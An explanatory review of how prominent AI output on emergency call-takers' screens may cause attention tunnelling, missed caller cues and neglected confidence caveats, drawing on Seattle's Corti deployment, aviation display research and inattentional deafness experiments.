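# Attention tunnelling on prominent AI displays in emergency call-taking: missed caller cues and ignored confidence caveats

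## Emergency call-taking and the AI output on the call-taker's screen

Emergency call-takers answer calls to numbers such as 911 in the United States and 112 in Europe. They work out what has happened and where, and either decide on the response or pass the call to someone who does. In some centres, software now processes the call as it happens. It transcribes speech, marks certain words, shows alerts or suggests the type of emergency. The AI panel is the part of the screen that shows this output.

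Attention tunnelling means, roughly, focusing on one source of information for too long and neglecting others. The worry is that a bold word or pop-up on an AI panel will hold the call-taker's attention, causing them to miss something in the caller's voice or a small note about how uncertain the AI output is.

### From pick-up to dispatch

A call-taker usually asks first for the address and a callback number, because with the right address an ambulance can find the caller even if the line drops after ten seconds. The call-taker then asks an open question about what has happened, followed by closed ones. On medical calls, the two most important closed questions are whether the person is awake and whether they are breathing normally. If both answers are no, the heart may have stopped, and the call-taker should get the caller to start chest compressions without finishing the questionnaire. Otherwise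 the questions continue, usually from a written protocol, until the call-taker can choose a category and a priority.

Other software acts on the chosen category. Garcia and Jones (2022) explained in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, an audit of the Seattle Fire Department's dispatch system, that the system recommends which types of unit to send based on the caller's reported problem and location. A wrong category can therefore lead to the wrong vehicles being sent. In a small centre, the call-taker may also send the units by radio. In a larger one, a colleague does that while the call-taker stays on the line, gives first-aid instructions and listens for any change. American agencies often use "dispatcher" for both jobs.

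Call-takers typically do all of this across several monitors. One shows the caller's number and approximate location, another the dispatch form and another a map, and the protocol's questions need space too. Call-takers often listen, talk, read and type at the same time. Most of the written material stays on the screen until someone looks at it, while sounds in the call are gone once they have passed. A caller cue is anything in the call that carries information about the emergency, including tone, pauses, breathing and background noise as well as words.

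The call-taker also can't tell from the ringing which calls will need this much care. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the traditional arrangement, in which all calls pass through one queue regardless of urgency. When calls surge and staff are short, the queue slows down for everyone. The agency uses this problem to argue for bringing in AI, and call-takers would be reading an AI panel under much the same conditions.

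### What the panel shows

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes a typical sequence. A tool transcribes the call live, software picks out emergency-related keywords, and a written alert helps the call-taker identify the emergency and enter the call quickly. Some products also transcribe in several languages or automatically notify other units, such as real-time crime centres. Products differ in which of these steps they display. The table lists the main types and where each could show a confidence caveat, which is any statement or mark that indicates how likely the output is to be wrong.

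| Output | What goes in | What appears | Possible confidence caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live transcript | Call audio | Running text of the conversation | Marks on words the software recognised poorly |
| Translation | Speech in another language | Text or speech in the call-taker's language | Marks on doubtful phrases |
| Highlighted keywords | The transcript | Coloured or bold words, such as "gun" | Usually none: a word either lights up or stays plain |
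| Alert | The transcript, sometimes also the sound of the voice | A pop-up message | The score behind the alert, if the designer displays it |
| Suggested classification | The transcript, sometimes also the call-taker's entries | A category, such as "Fall" | A percentage beside the category |
| Risk score | Answers, age and other details of the case | A number or colour for how ill the patient may be | A range around the number |

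Real products combine these. Motorola Solutions (2026) announced AI features for real-time translation and for "pre-dispatch intelligence" that goes to first responders. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a tool named CORA silently helps staff keep track of vital details during emergency calls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish 911 now using AI to field calls*. The Danish company Corti, which supplies the live alerts in Seattle, also sells software, announced in 2021, that lets agencies write and manage the protocols call-takers follow in real time.

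An early error can affect later outputs, because these often depend on earlier ones. If the transcript has "now breathing" where the caller said "not breathing", the keywords, alert and classification will all be based on the wrong words. Transcripts also tend to omit non-speech sounds, such as gasps. A system that works only from text cannot detect sounds the transcript omits, though one that analyses the audio directly might.

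An alert can omit how confident the software is. The software typically computes a score for each call and shows a message when the score passes a threshold set by its designers, so a call that barely passes produces the same pop-up as one that passes easily. Showing a risk score creates a different problem, because people can easily mistake it for a confidence caveat. A call-taker with two seconds to spare may not distinguish "78% risk", which describes the patient, from "78% confidence", which describes the software's own label.

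The Seattle Fire Department is also piloting a different Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients at the scene. Under the procedure in the department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), a crew member reviews and corrects the transcript before a language model extracts anything from it, then checks the extract. Call-takers don't have time for these checks during an emergency call.

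### How common AI panels are

At the end of 2026, interest in AI is widespread among emergency centres, but live AI panels are probably much rarer than the headline survey figure suggests. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, a news item of 3 December on the trade site EMS1, reported that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating AI". This category is broad, and "evaluating" could arguably include a centre whose director has only seen a sales demonstration. The figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Because the respondents were individuals, the headline doesn't show how many centres the percentage is based on. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

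An earlier survey, the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1, breaks down AI use by tool. NENA, the 911 association, ran it with Carbyne, a company that sells emergency-call software, according to NENA's *ICYMI* (2025). Police1 put the number of respondents at 1,379. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that 42% of centres were not yet using AI but wanted to, which is a different measure from the later survey's 42%. Among centres that had adopted AI, only one in four used it for real-time transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

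Much of the remaining use doesn't involve live emergency calls. Long Beach, California, is bringing in AI to review the quality of all its roughly 600,000 yearly calls, of which supervisors used to check about 2% by hand. The vendor says around 250 other centres use the same product (Buono, 2026). The main results in an NTIA paper, which draws on four site visits and 14 interviews, are falls in non-emergency call volume of up to 40% at one centre and 36% on average at another. Neither kind of tool needs to show anything to a call-taker during a call, so the 42% is better read as a loose upper limit on the use of live AI panels than as an estimate of it.

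### The dispute in Seattle

A newspaper investigation revealed the best-documented live panel in the United States. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Corti's software processes every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for a nurse-staffed advice line in Texas. The department had worked with Corti since 2019, at first only to check completed calls, and switched on the live prompts in December 2023 without telling callers or the public.

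The department's defence is that a person makes the decision. An assistant chief told Beekman that dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and Corti says its product supports clinical judgement without overriding it. At a later council hearing, the fire chief said that a message can appear on the screen because of the caller's words, pace and tone, and that the dispatcher then decides whether to transfer the call (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Neither article mentions a confidence figure on the prompt.

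Critics object to the secrecy and to the lack of results. In May 2026 the department had no measures to share of whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. Officials have since said that the University of Washington is evaluating it. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo had warned of possible bias by accent, disability and race, and that the warning went unaddressed before the live launch. It also reported that experts now want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. If the software handles some accents badly, dispatchers most need to look away from the panel and listen when callers have those accents.

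The prompts appear to have changed what dispatchers do. In Corti's 2024 news release, the department's medical director credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line; the department later corrected the figure to 32%. The director had also hoped that dispatchers would use the line at more similar rates, but he said they did not. The 32% rise could mean that dispatchers had been overlooking suitable calls and the prompts reminded them, but it could equally mean that they listened less closely after reading a prompt. Telling these explanations apart would require replaying the transferred calls and checking for cues that should have brought an ambulance.

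In 2022, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her case comes up in the dispute, but it can't show how the live prompts affect call-takers because it happened before the prompts existed.

### What attention tunnelling is

Attention tunnelling means focusing on one source, explanation or task for too long, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. A call-taker can tunnel on a source by reading the panel while the caller talks, on an explanation by treating the case as a fall and considering nothing else, or on a task by finishing the form before asking about breathing.

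Because the definition includes expected cost, a long look at the panel is not enough to show tunnelling. One also has to know how likely the call-taker was to miss a caller cue and how much harm that would do. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a cue will arrive in the next second and that a call-taker who is reading will miss it, and *c* is the harm of missing it. Another second on the panel makes sense only if its benefit exceeds *p* × *c*. While the caller spells out a street name that is already on the map, *p* is small and reading is sensible. When she has just gone quiet, the expected harm of another second of reading could be very high.

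The idea of attentional tunnelling comes from aviation. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) treated it as one cause of breakdowns in task management and reviewed evidence on the conditions that create it, including the location of head-up displays (which put information in the pilot's forward view), compelling three-dimensional displays, fault management, and the complacency that automation can induce. An AI panel is a form of automation, and even without 3D graphics it can be compelling, attracting and holding attention at the expense of other displays and tasks.

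Three other failures look similar from outside:

- Distraction pulls attention to something that has no bearing on the call. A colleague drops a tray and the call-taker misses a word. In tunnelling, the thing that holds attention is usually relevant, which makes it harder to notice that one has stayed too long.
- Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the automation did not flag. A call-taker hears gasping, sees "Fall" on the panel, and decides the software must be right. Her attention was fine and her weighing of the evidence was not.
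- Alarm fatigue is the wearing down of responses by too many alerts. After nine false cardiac arrest alerts in a week, a call-taker closes the tenth without reading it, and the tenth is correct. Here the panel gets too little attention.

The categories overlap, especially when automation bias means missing something the software did not flag. They can also leave identical records. If the log shows "Fall" on the panel and "fall" in the dispatch form, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the call-taker failed to hear the gasping or heard it and deferred to the label. The remedies differ, though. A quieter display might help with tunnelling but would make alarm fatigue worse if it hid the alerts that matter.

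### Two claims and an invented call

The worry consists of two independent claims. The first is that a prominent AI output makes call-takers miss caller cues. People miss things on emergency calls anyway, so this claim holds only if the same call-taker would miss more with the panel than without it. The second is that a prominent output makes call-takers ignore confidence caveats. Testing this requires a comparison with a plainer display that carries the same caveat, because people may neglect percentages whatever the type size.

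There is a reasonable case that AI displays help call-takers notice caller cues rather than miss them. *Beyond data entry* (Marcos, 2026) argues that automating transcription, translation and administrative work frees dispatchers to listen. A captain with the Missouri Sheriff's Association described to the Miami Herald a hypothetical five-second call in which a busy dispatcher does not flag a whispered plea for help as urgent, but an AI system detects the fear in the caller's voice. AI panels could plausibly help call-takers catch some cues and cause them to miss others. They may also have little effect either way. In a Copenhagen trial, alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.

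An example makes the claims easier to handle. The following call is invented.

A woman calls to say that her husband has fallen, and slow gasping can be heard behind her voice. The AI panel shows "Fall" in large type, with "78% confidence" in small type beneath it.

Gasping of this kind is common in the first minutes after the heart stops. It moves little air, and callers often mistake it for breathing or snoring. The label on the panel may still be accurate, because the husband did fall, possibly because his heart stopped. If the software's percentages match its record, about 22 of every 100 calls given this label at 78% belong in some other category, and the figure doesn't show which one.

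The call-taker might miss the gasping, or attribute it to pain from the fall. She might also miss the small type, or read it and not know what to do differently at 78% than at 95%. Each of these leads to the same entry in the dispatch form. Asking whether he is breathing normally, a question from the start of any medical call, would catch the error.

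## How a prominent display draws and holds the eyes

In the invented call, the call-taker may glance at the word "Fall" because it has just appeared in large type, then go on reading because new text keeps arriving on the panel. Drawing the eyes and holding them are separate effects. An icon that flashes red for a second draws a glance but leaves little to look at afterwards. A live transcript in small grey type might draw no glances, yet keep someone reading for half a minute once she has started.

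### Drawing attention and holding it

Much of a display's pull on the eyes comes from its salience, meaning how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. In *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) ranked events by salience for a NASA program that simulates pilots. A change that adds no brightness scores 1, one that adds brightness scores 2, one in both position and brightness scores 3, and repeated flashing scores 4. In this scheme a display is salient only while something is happening on it, so "Fall" would stand out when it appears but not afterwards. Other versions of the model also count steady contrast with the background, so in those a large coloured label stays salient for as long as it is there.

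People can miss an alert even when it stands out. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that task demands and the rest of the display also affect whether people notice it.

Wickens and Yeh (2018), in *Display Compellingness*, a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, write that people look at a compelling display more often and for longer each time. They suspect that realism, motion, colour, an immersive 3D view and a position in the forward line of sight make a display compelling. An AI panel could easily have colour and motion.

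A compelling display is often useful. For example, a pilot flying in cloud should stare at the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, because only cloud is visible through the windows.

It is hard to tell from a long look alone whether a display is compelling, because people also look longer at things that are difficult to read. A call-taker may spend ten seconds on a transcript only because it is garbled. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, also warn of circular reasoning, in which researchers call a task compelling because it resists interruption, then explain the resistance by saying the task is compelling. To avoid this, researchers can specify before the experiment which features they suspect make a display compelling, then compare displays that differ in those features.

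Realism can also affect how much people trust a display. Wickens and Yeh describe a simulator experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots saw weather data at higher or lower resolution. At both resolutions, the data could be up to 12 minutes old. Pilots with the higher-resolution data kept flying into bad weather for longer, as if the extra detail made it safe to pick a way through. A crisp one-word label could plausibly have a similar effect on a call-taker, though this would be a problem of trust as much as attention.

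A problem can hold people's attention even without an especially compelling display. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) cites the 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401, in which the crew, preoccupied with a landing-gear fault, ignored audible warnings about their descent. A call-taker trying to work out why the panel shows the wrong address could become similarly preoccupied.

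### The SEEV model

SEEV stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Researchers developed it to predict where people look in large, changing scenes such as cockpits. In the version that Gore and colleagues give, the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI) is a weighted sum:

P(AOI) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

The capital letters describe the display and the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects where the person looks. One can divide each area's sum by the total for all areas to get its share of looking.

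- **Salience (S)** is how strongly the area stands out. A flashing alert raises it.
- **Effort (EF)** is the work of moving the eyes there, and the only term that reduces looking. Gore and colleagues take the angle from the current point of gaze and divide it by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. A monitor 45 degrees away would score 0.5.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will be there. Modellers use the rate of change as a stand-in. An altimeter falling at a steady rate scores zero, because the pilot already knows what it will show.
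- **Value (V)** is the importance of seeing what is there, or the cost of missing it. For each task, the modeller multiplies the task's importance by the area's relevance to it, then adds up the results.

Gore and colleagues calculate the value term for a pilot who has to avoid collisions (importance 0.8) and hold speed and heading (importance 0.2). The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding collisions and 0.1 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight instrument is relevant only to holding speed and heading, with a relevance of 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

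Measuring expectancy by rate of change gives a live transcript a high score, because its text changes every second or so. But the call-taker has just heard most of the words in it, so if the model is right about what draws her eyes, she could look at the transcript often and learn very little from it.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They also extended the model to predict what pilots miss. Their simulated eye makes two fixations a second, and the program counts a miss if the eye has not landed on an event within 7.5 seconds. Predicted and observed miss rates across six flight conditions correlated at 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the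 observed rate. The fit is decent, but the researchers chose the 7.5-second limit because it suited the data.

### A worked example

Suppose "Fall" has just appeared and the call-taker is looking at it. She could keep looking at the label, turn to the protocol questions beside it, or read the confidence caveat in small type below. The scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 3, and every weight is 1.

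| Area | S | EF | EX | V | Total | Share of looking | Share from expectancy and value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 50% | 33% |
| Protocol questions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 36% | 42% |
| Caveat line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14% | 25% |

For the label, the sum is 3 − 0 + 2 + 2 = 7. The three totals add up to 14, so the label gets half of the looking. The last column leaves out salience and effort and counts only the reasons to look that concern information. These come to 4 for the label, 5 for the protocol questions and 3 for the caveat, out of 12, so the protocol questions should get the most attention. In the model, tunnelling is the difference between an item's share of looking and its share on information alone. The label gets 17 percentage points more than its information justifies, and the caveat gets 11 fewer.

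The gap is arguably too wide, because effort can be a fair reason not to look. An eye movement takes time, and a sensible call-taker would allow for that. Putting effort back and leaving out only salience gives shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. The label's excess then shrinks to 10 points, all due to its salience.

The example only illustrates how the terms combine, since different scores would give different percentages. It has no row for the caller because this version of SEEV predicts where people look, and the gasping in the background isn't on any monitor. A call-taker who spends half her looking time on the label might still hear the gasping clearly.

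### Head-up displays

Much of the evidence on compelling displays comes from aviation, where concern about them began with head-up displays. These project instrument symbols onto glass in the pilot's forward view. With conventional "head-down" instruments, the pilot has to look down into the cockpit and back up again.

In an early NASA simulation, pilots with a head-up display were more likely to miss an aircraft moving onto the runway in front of them. de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) recount in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* that two of the eight pilots never detected it. Eight pilots are too few for a firm conclusion, and the original study included no statistical tests of the difference.

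Larger comparisons have favoured the head-up display. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs pooled 22 studies that compared head-up with head-down positions, both for controlling the aircraft and for noticing events. According to Wickens and Yeh's summary, the head-up position was significantly better overall because pilots spent less time moving their eyes. Pilots using it were slightly worse at noticing separate events, but only during landing, and the difference was statistically significant only when the event was unexpected. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the advantages "far outweigh" the disadvantages, which they suggest addressing through training.

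A later analysis complicates the claim about unexpected events. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies of unexpected events in flight and separated truly surprising ones, such as the only failure in an otherwise normal session, from ones that followed an earlier failure. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. The miss rate was higher with a head-up display only for the less surprising events (40% against 28%). For the truly surprising events, pilots with a head-up display missed fewer (37% against 48%), though that difference could be chance. The researchers suspect that the mix of studies explains this result. Some of the studies without a head-up display used another display that kept pilots looking down, which would have raised the miss rate in those studies.

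We can't assume that either the benefit or the drawback carries straight over to emergency calls. A head-up display helps by putting two things the pilot must see in the same line of sight. An AI panel usually takes up another part of the screen, and the call-taker can't see the caller at all. Any benefit to the call-taker would have to come from something else, such as less typing.

### Synthetic vision

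Synthetic-vision displays are a closer match, because what pilots miss is located away from the compelling display. These displays show the terrain ahead in 3D, often with a "highway in the sky", a tunnel or series of boxes for the pilot to fly through. This makes it much easier to stay on course.

Wickens and Yeh describe seven simulator studies that compared a synthetic-vision display carrying such a highway with conventional flight instruments. Occasionally an unexpected hazard, typically a blimp or an unmanned aircraft, appeared in the outside scene but not on any of the navigation displays. Pilots missed 52% of these hazards with the synthetic-vision display and 28% with the conventional instruments. Both were head-down, so position can't explain the difference. One of the studies tracked eye movements and found that pilots spent a larger share of their time looking at the highway display,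 as one would expect from tunnelling.

The display hurt performance only on hazards that it left out, such as the blimp. This is a concern for call-taking because a transcript may omit a caller's gasp, and a call-taker who relies on the display would then get no hint of it.

In the 25-study analysis, pilots missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window when flying with a highway display, compared with 33% without one. These figures probably come partly from the same simulator work as the 52% and 28%, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

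Wickens and colleagues reproduced this effect in their model by setting the main flight instrument's value and expectancy to 1.0 each for the highway display, and to 0.3 and 0.4 for flying without it. They didn't need to make the display more salient. Pilots in the model neglected the window because the highway was worth looking at and kept changing. An AI panel could hold a call-taker's attention for the same reasons even in plain black type, especially once she has learned that it is usually right.

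Looking at a display more doesn't always cause harm. In a study described by Wickens and Yeh, Yeh and colleagues gave airline crews an electronic map for taxiing in poor visibility. When the map included a moving symbol for their own aircraft, captains looked at the map substantially more and out of the window less. They taxied just as well and were no slower to respond when the symbol unexpectedly failed. The symbol may have helped captains find their position with less effort. An eye-tracking study of call-takers would therefore need to measure both missed cues and time spent looking at the panel.

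### When the compelling display helped

The strongest counter-evidence is Iani and Wickens's experiment. Forty pilots flew three simulated approaches to an airport. Half had a tunnel to follow on a synthetic-vision display, and half got the same guidance as written commands on a separate panel. During the third approach, a storm on the small navigation map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between two paths to the runway. The storm moved too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened. For half of the pilots in each group, an air traffic controller also announced the weather by radio.

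Pilots who flew with the tunnel noticed the storm more often than those who flew without it, the opposite of what we would expect if the tunnel had caused attention tunnelling. Afterwards, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel reported the change, compared with 20% of the others. With no radio call, 40% of the pilots with the tunnel reported it and none of the others did.

Iani and Wickens attribute this to lower workload, because the tunnel made flying easy enough to leave pilots with attention to spare. Pilots with the tunnel strayed from the path by about 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres for the rest. Iani and Wickens add that earlier studies had used truly surprising events outside the aircraft, whereas these pilots were expected to check the weather and the storm appeared on a cockpit display.

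The experiment was small, with five pilots in each combination of conditions, and it relied on what pilots remembered noticing. Even so, it is evidence against the assumption that an engaging display must make people miss things. It also lends some support to the argument that automation frees call-takers to listen, at least for signs they already expect. The argument is harder to make for background sounds they don't expect.

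The radio call also raised the share of pilots who noticed the storm, without making them fly worse. But the call was a controller speaking directly to the pilot, so the result is only weak evidence of whether someone absorbed in a screen would notice a faint noise behind a caller's voice.

### Looking at something without noticing it

In the head-up studies, some pilots failed to see an aircraft on the runway even though the runway was right behind the symbols. One explanation is object-based attention, the idea that people attend to groups of things that seem to belong together, however far apart they are. Colour and shared movement help to form these groups. The symbols stay still on the glass while the ground moves behind them, so the symbols form one group and the outside world forms another.

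*Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993) tested this with 20 students watching a simple simulated landing on a computer. A three-letter cue appeared either on the display symbols or on the runway. It indicated whether to look for a target shape among the symbols or on the runway, and the shapes appeared a quarter of a second later. The researchers kept the distances between items roughly equal, so the eyes had no farther to move between the two groups than within one.

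When the cue was on the symbols and the target was on the runway, students took 148 milliseconds longer than when both were on the runway. Going from the runway to the symbols added 63 milliseconds. Students also seemed to shut out the group they weren't using. A conflicting shape there made no measurable difference to their speed if they had never needed to attend to that group, but slowed them by 33 milliseconds if they had started in it. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance for speed but held for errors.

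A delay of a seventh of a second matters little on an emergency call. McCann and colleagues argue that the delay would be much longer in a real cockpit, because their students knew a switch was coming on half of the trials and weren't flying an aircraft. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how much longer the delay would be.

Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, found that separate elements act as one object if they move together. They also found that attention to an object works mainly by inhibiting everything else, and that people's deliberate focus changes the effect. On an AI panel, a coloured label that slides into view could form a separate group from a still, grey caveat line. The call-taker might then read the label and miss the caveat one centimetre below it. No experiment here tested that layout,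 so this is a guess from the theory.

de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard took the question onto a real road. Twenty-four drivers followed a car along a closed test track while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They also had to call out when they saw the lead car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small grey target at the roadside. Out of 576 such events, drivers missed 42 and responded late to another 18. The odds of detecting something in time were about three times as high with no text as with one-line messages, and more than five times as high as with three-line messages. The differences between one, two and three lines could be chance.

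Eye tracking showed that in 33 of the missed events, the driver's gaze was on the object for at least a tenth of a second. Twenty-nine of these involved the brake light, which was straight ahead. No driver completely missed the child mannequin. The researchers had predicted that drivers would overlook lower-value objects more often, but the mannequin was also 1.2 metres tall and the roadside target only 18 centimetres, so size may explain much of the difference between them.

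The eye-tracking figure also needs some caution. The text lay over the view of the car ahead, so a driver reading a message could have had her eyes on the brake light without trying to look at it. The study also didn't test drivers reading the same text on a lower screen, so it shows that reading while driving makes people miss things, but not how much the display's position or prominence contributed. *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects*, a 2025 dissertation, treats a compelling display and a difficult task as two causes of tunnelling that researchers have mostly studied separately. Longer messages mainly make the task more difficult.

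An eye-tracking recording of a call-taker looking at "78% confidence" on the AI panel would not prove that she had taken it in.

### How much is salience and how much is expectancy

The SEEV model treats salience and expectancy as separate terms, but on real displays they tend to go together because things that change often also move a lot. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders asked people to watch several dials and respond whenever a pointer crossed a line. They looked more at the dials whose pointers moved faster, almost in proportion to the speed. Senders concluded that people learn how often each dial needs checking. This idea became the basis of the expectancy term.

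Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, ran a modified version of the task with 33 students, who watched six dials in one-minute videos. In half of the trials, the students could see the whole screen. In the other half, a window that followed their gaze showed only the dial they were looking at, so a moving pointer elsewhere could not catch their eye.

The students behaved much like Senders's observers with the full view, but spread their looks far more evenly with the window. The slope relating how often they looked at a dial to the speed of its signal fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and they detected 31% of crossings instead of 47%. Much of what looked like learned expectation was apparently a response to movement at the edge of vision.

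Expectation still played some part. Within each minute, students looked more and more at the faster dials, even when the window hid the rest. A minute is a short time to learn a display, and Senders had his observers practise for up to 30 hours.

These results suggest that salience is more powerful and more useful than Senders's account allowed. The moving pointers pulled the students' eyes towards dials that needed watching, and the students performed worse without that pull. Eisma and colleagues therefore recommend making critical elements salient. A highlight on the wrong word would draw the eyes just as well, so the advice works only if the salient element is the important one.

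The balance between the two terms also affects how experienced staff would respond to an AI panel. If call-takers look at a scrolling transcript because they expect to learn something from it, they may look less after a few weeks of seeing it repeat what they have heard. If the movement itself draws their eyes, experience may help much less. We can't tell from one-minute trials with students which would happen after a year of night shifts.

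## How reading a screen affects listening to a caller

A call-taker who is reading the AI panel may miss sounds on the call, even though she doesn't need her eyes to listen. Experiments suggest that people who are busy with something else often fail to notice sounds, even ones they could otherwise hear easily. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness.

In the invented call, inattentional deafness would mean that the call-taker does not notice the gasping in her headset while she reads "Fall" on the screen. She would later say truthfully that she heard nothing unusual.

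### Two theories of how sight and hearing compete

Multiple resource theory, which Wickens developed in the 1980s, holds that people have several partly separate supplies of mental capacity. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they draw on the same supplies. The theory sorts tasks by the sense they use, by whether the material is verbal or spatial, and by whether the person is taking something in or responding to it. Applied to a call-taker, it gives roughly these predictions:

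| Two things done at once | What they share | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript and following the caller's words | Verbal material, and both involve taking something in | High |
| Checking the map and following the caller's words | Both involve taking something in | Lower |
| Typing notes and following the caller's words | Verbal material | Moderate |
| Reading the transcript and noticing a gasp | Both involve taking something in | Lower |

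The last row is mildly reassuring. A gasp isn't language, so reading should interfere less with hearing it than with understanding speech. But under the theory, interference also depends on the total difficulty of the two tasks. If the transcript is hard enough to read, the call-taker may have little capacity left for anything else.

*Establishing gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search* summarises perceptual load theory, which is associated with the psychologist Nilli Lavie. The theory holds that people have limited perceptual capacity and always use all of it. Any capacity the main task doesn't use goes to other things, whether or not the person wants to notice them. A hard task therefore makes people less distractible, but also more likely to miss something important. If sight and hearing share this capacity, a demanding visual task should make people miss sounds.

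A transcript in small grey type, full of recognition errors, could interfere more with listening to the caller than a bold "Fall" on the same panel, even though "Fall" attracts the eyes more. A call-taker can read "Fall" in an instant, so its perceptual load is low, while the transcript would take much more effort to read.

### Missing a tone during a visual task

Macdonald and Lavie tested the prediction in 2011. People looked at a cross on a screen and judged either its colour (low load) or which arm was slightly longer (high load). On the final trial, a brief tone played through their headphones as the cross appeared, and the researchers then asked whether they had noticed it. *The unnoticed zoo* reports that 21 of 28 people noticed the tone under low load and only seven did under high load. In another version, both groups judged length, but the difference was obvious for one group and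 subtle for the other. The effect was weaker but still present, according to Scientific American's *Hey, Did You Hear?*

Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, cite a drop in awareness of a tone from 88% to 21% in one of the 2011 experiments, but say such figures may exaggerate deafness. Each person got only one tone, didn't expect it, and answered a question about it after finishing the visual task, so some may have heard it and forgotten, or been unsure and said no.

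In their own experiments, the researchers dealt with these problems by telling people to listen for the tone and playing it many times. In the first, 18 people searched for an X or an N in a ring of six letters shown for a tenth of a second. Half had an easy search, in which the other letters were small Os, and half had a hard search, in which they were angular letters such as K and W. On 17% of trials, a quiet tone played within background noise. The easy-search group detected 82% of the tones, and the hard-search group detected 45%.

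To separate hearing from willingness to say yes, Raveh and Lavie calculated a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who says yes more readily gets more hits but also more false alarms, so d′ rises only if they can tell whether a tone is present. Average d′ was 3.36 with the easy search and 1.34 with the hard one. False alarms rose from about 2% to 9%, so people doing the hard search weren't missing tones because they were more reluctant to say yes.

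In the second experiment, another 18 people responded to the tone before the letters, so they had little time to forget it. They detected 81% of tones under low load and 51% under high load. The third experiment, with 14 people, played the tone on half of all trials, and sensitivity to it still fell under high load. The groups were small, but the result held in all four of Raveh and Lavie's experiments.

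The 45% and 51% figures may not apply to gasping on a call, because the tone lasted a tenth of a second, whereas gasps recur. If a call-taker had a 45% chance of noticing each gasp, independently of the others, she would miss five in a row only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But the chances probably aren't independent, because a call-taker absorbed in the panel during the first gasp may still be absorbed in it during the fifth.

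Molloy and colleagues reported in *Inattentional Deafness* (2015) that visual load weakens the brain's response to sound. News stories announced that screens make people temporarily deaf. Simons (2015), in *Visual Effort and Inattentional Deafness*, pointed out that earlier work had already shown that people miss tones, and that the new finding was the link between missed tones and the brain's response. The physiological evidence is mixed. Raveh and Lavie describe two earlier studies by one research group that used nearly identical visual tasks. One found that high load weakened a small reflex triggered by sound, and the other found no change in the brain's response to irrelevant sounds.

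There is also reason to expect hearing to hold up well. Murphy, Fraenkel and Dalton describe it as an early-warning system that has to detect changes even when the main task is demanding. *The unnoticed zoo* reports that Murphy and colleagues found no effect of perceptual load in four experiments. Those experiments varied the difficulty of a listening task, so they don't contradict the results for visual tasks, but they suggest that the theory fits hearing less well than vision.

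### Missing an alarm in the cockpit

Pilots have more at stake than students searching for letters, and the sounds they miss are designed to be noticed. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues had 28 pilots make two landings in a simulator. An alarm sounded during both, signalling a landing-gear fault according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). The alarm was the only difficulty in one landing, but in the other the pilots were also dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can be dangerous near the ground.

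All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the calm landing, but 11 of them (39%) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately during the windshear. Only three of those 11 had flown the calm landing first. Encountering the alarm once apparently made pilots more likely to notice it again.

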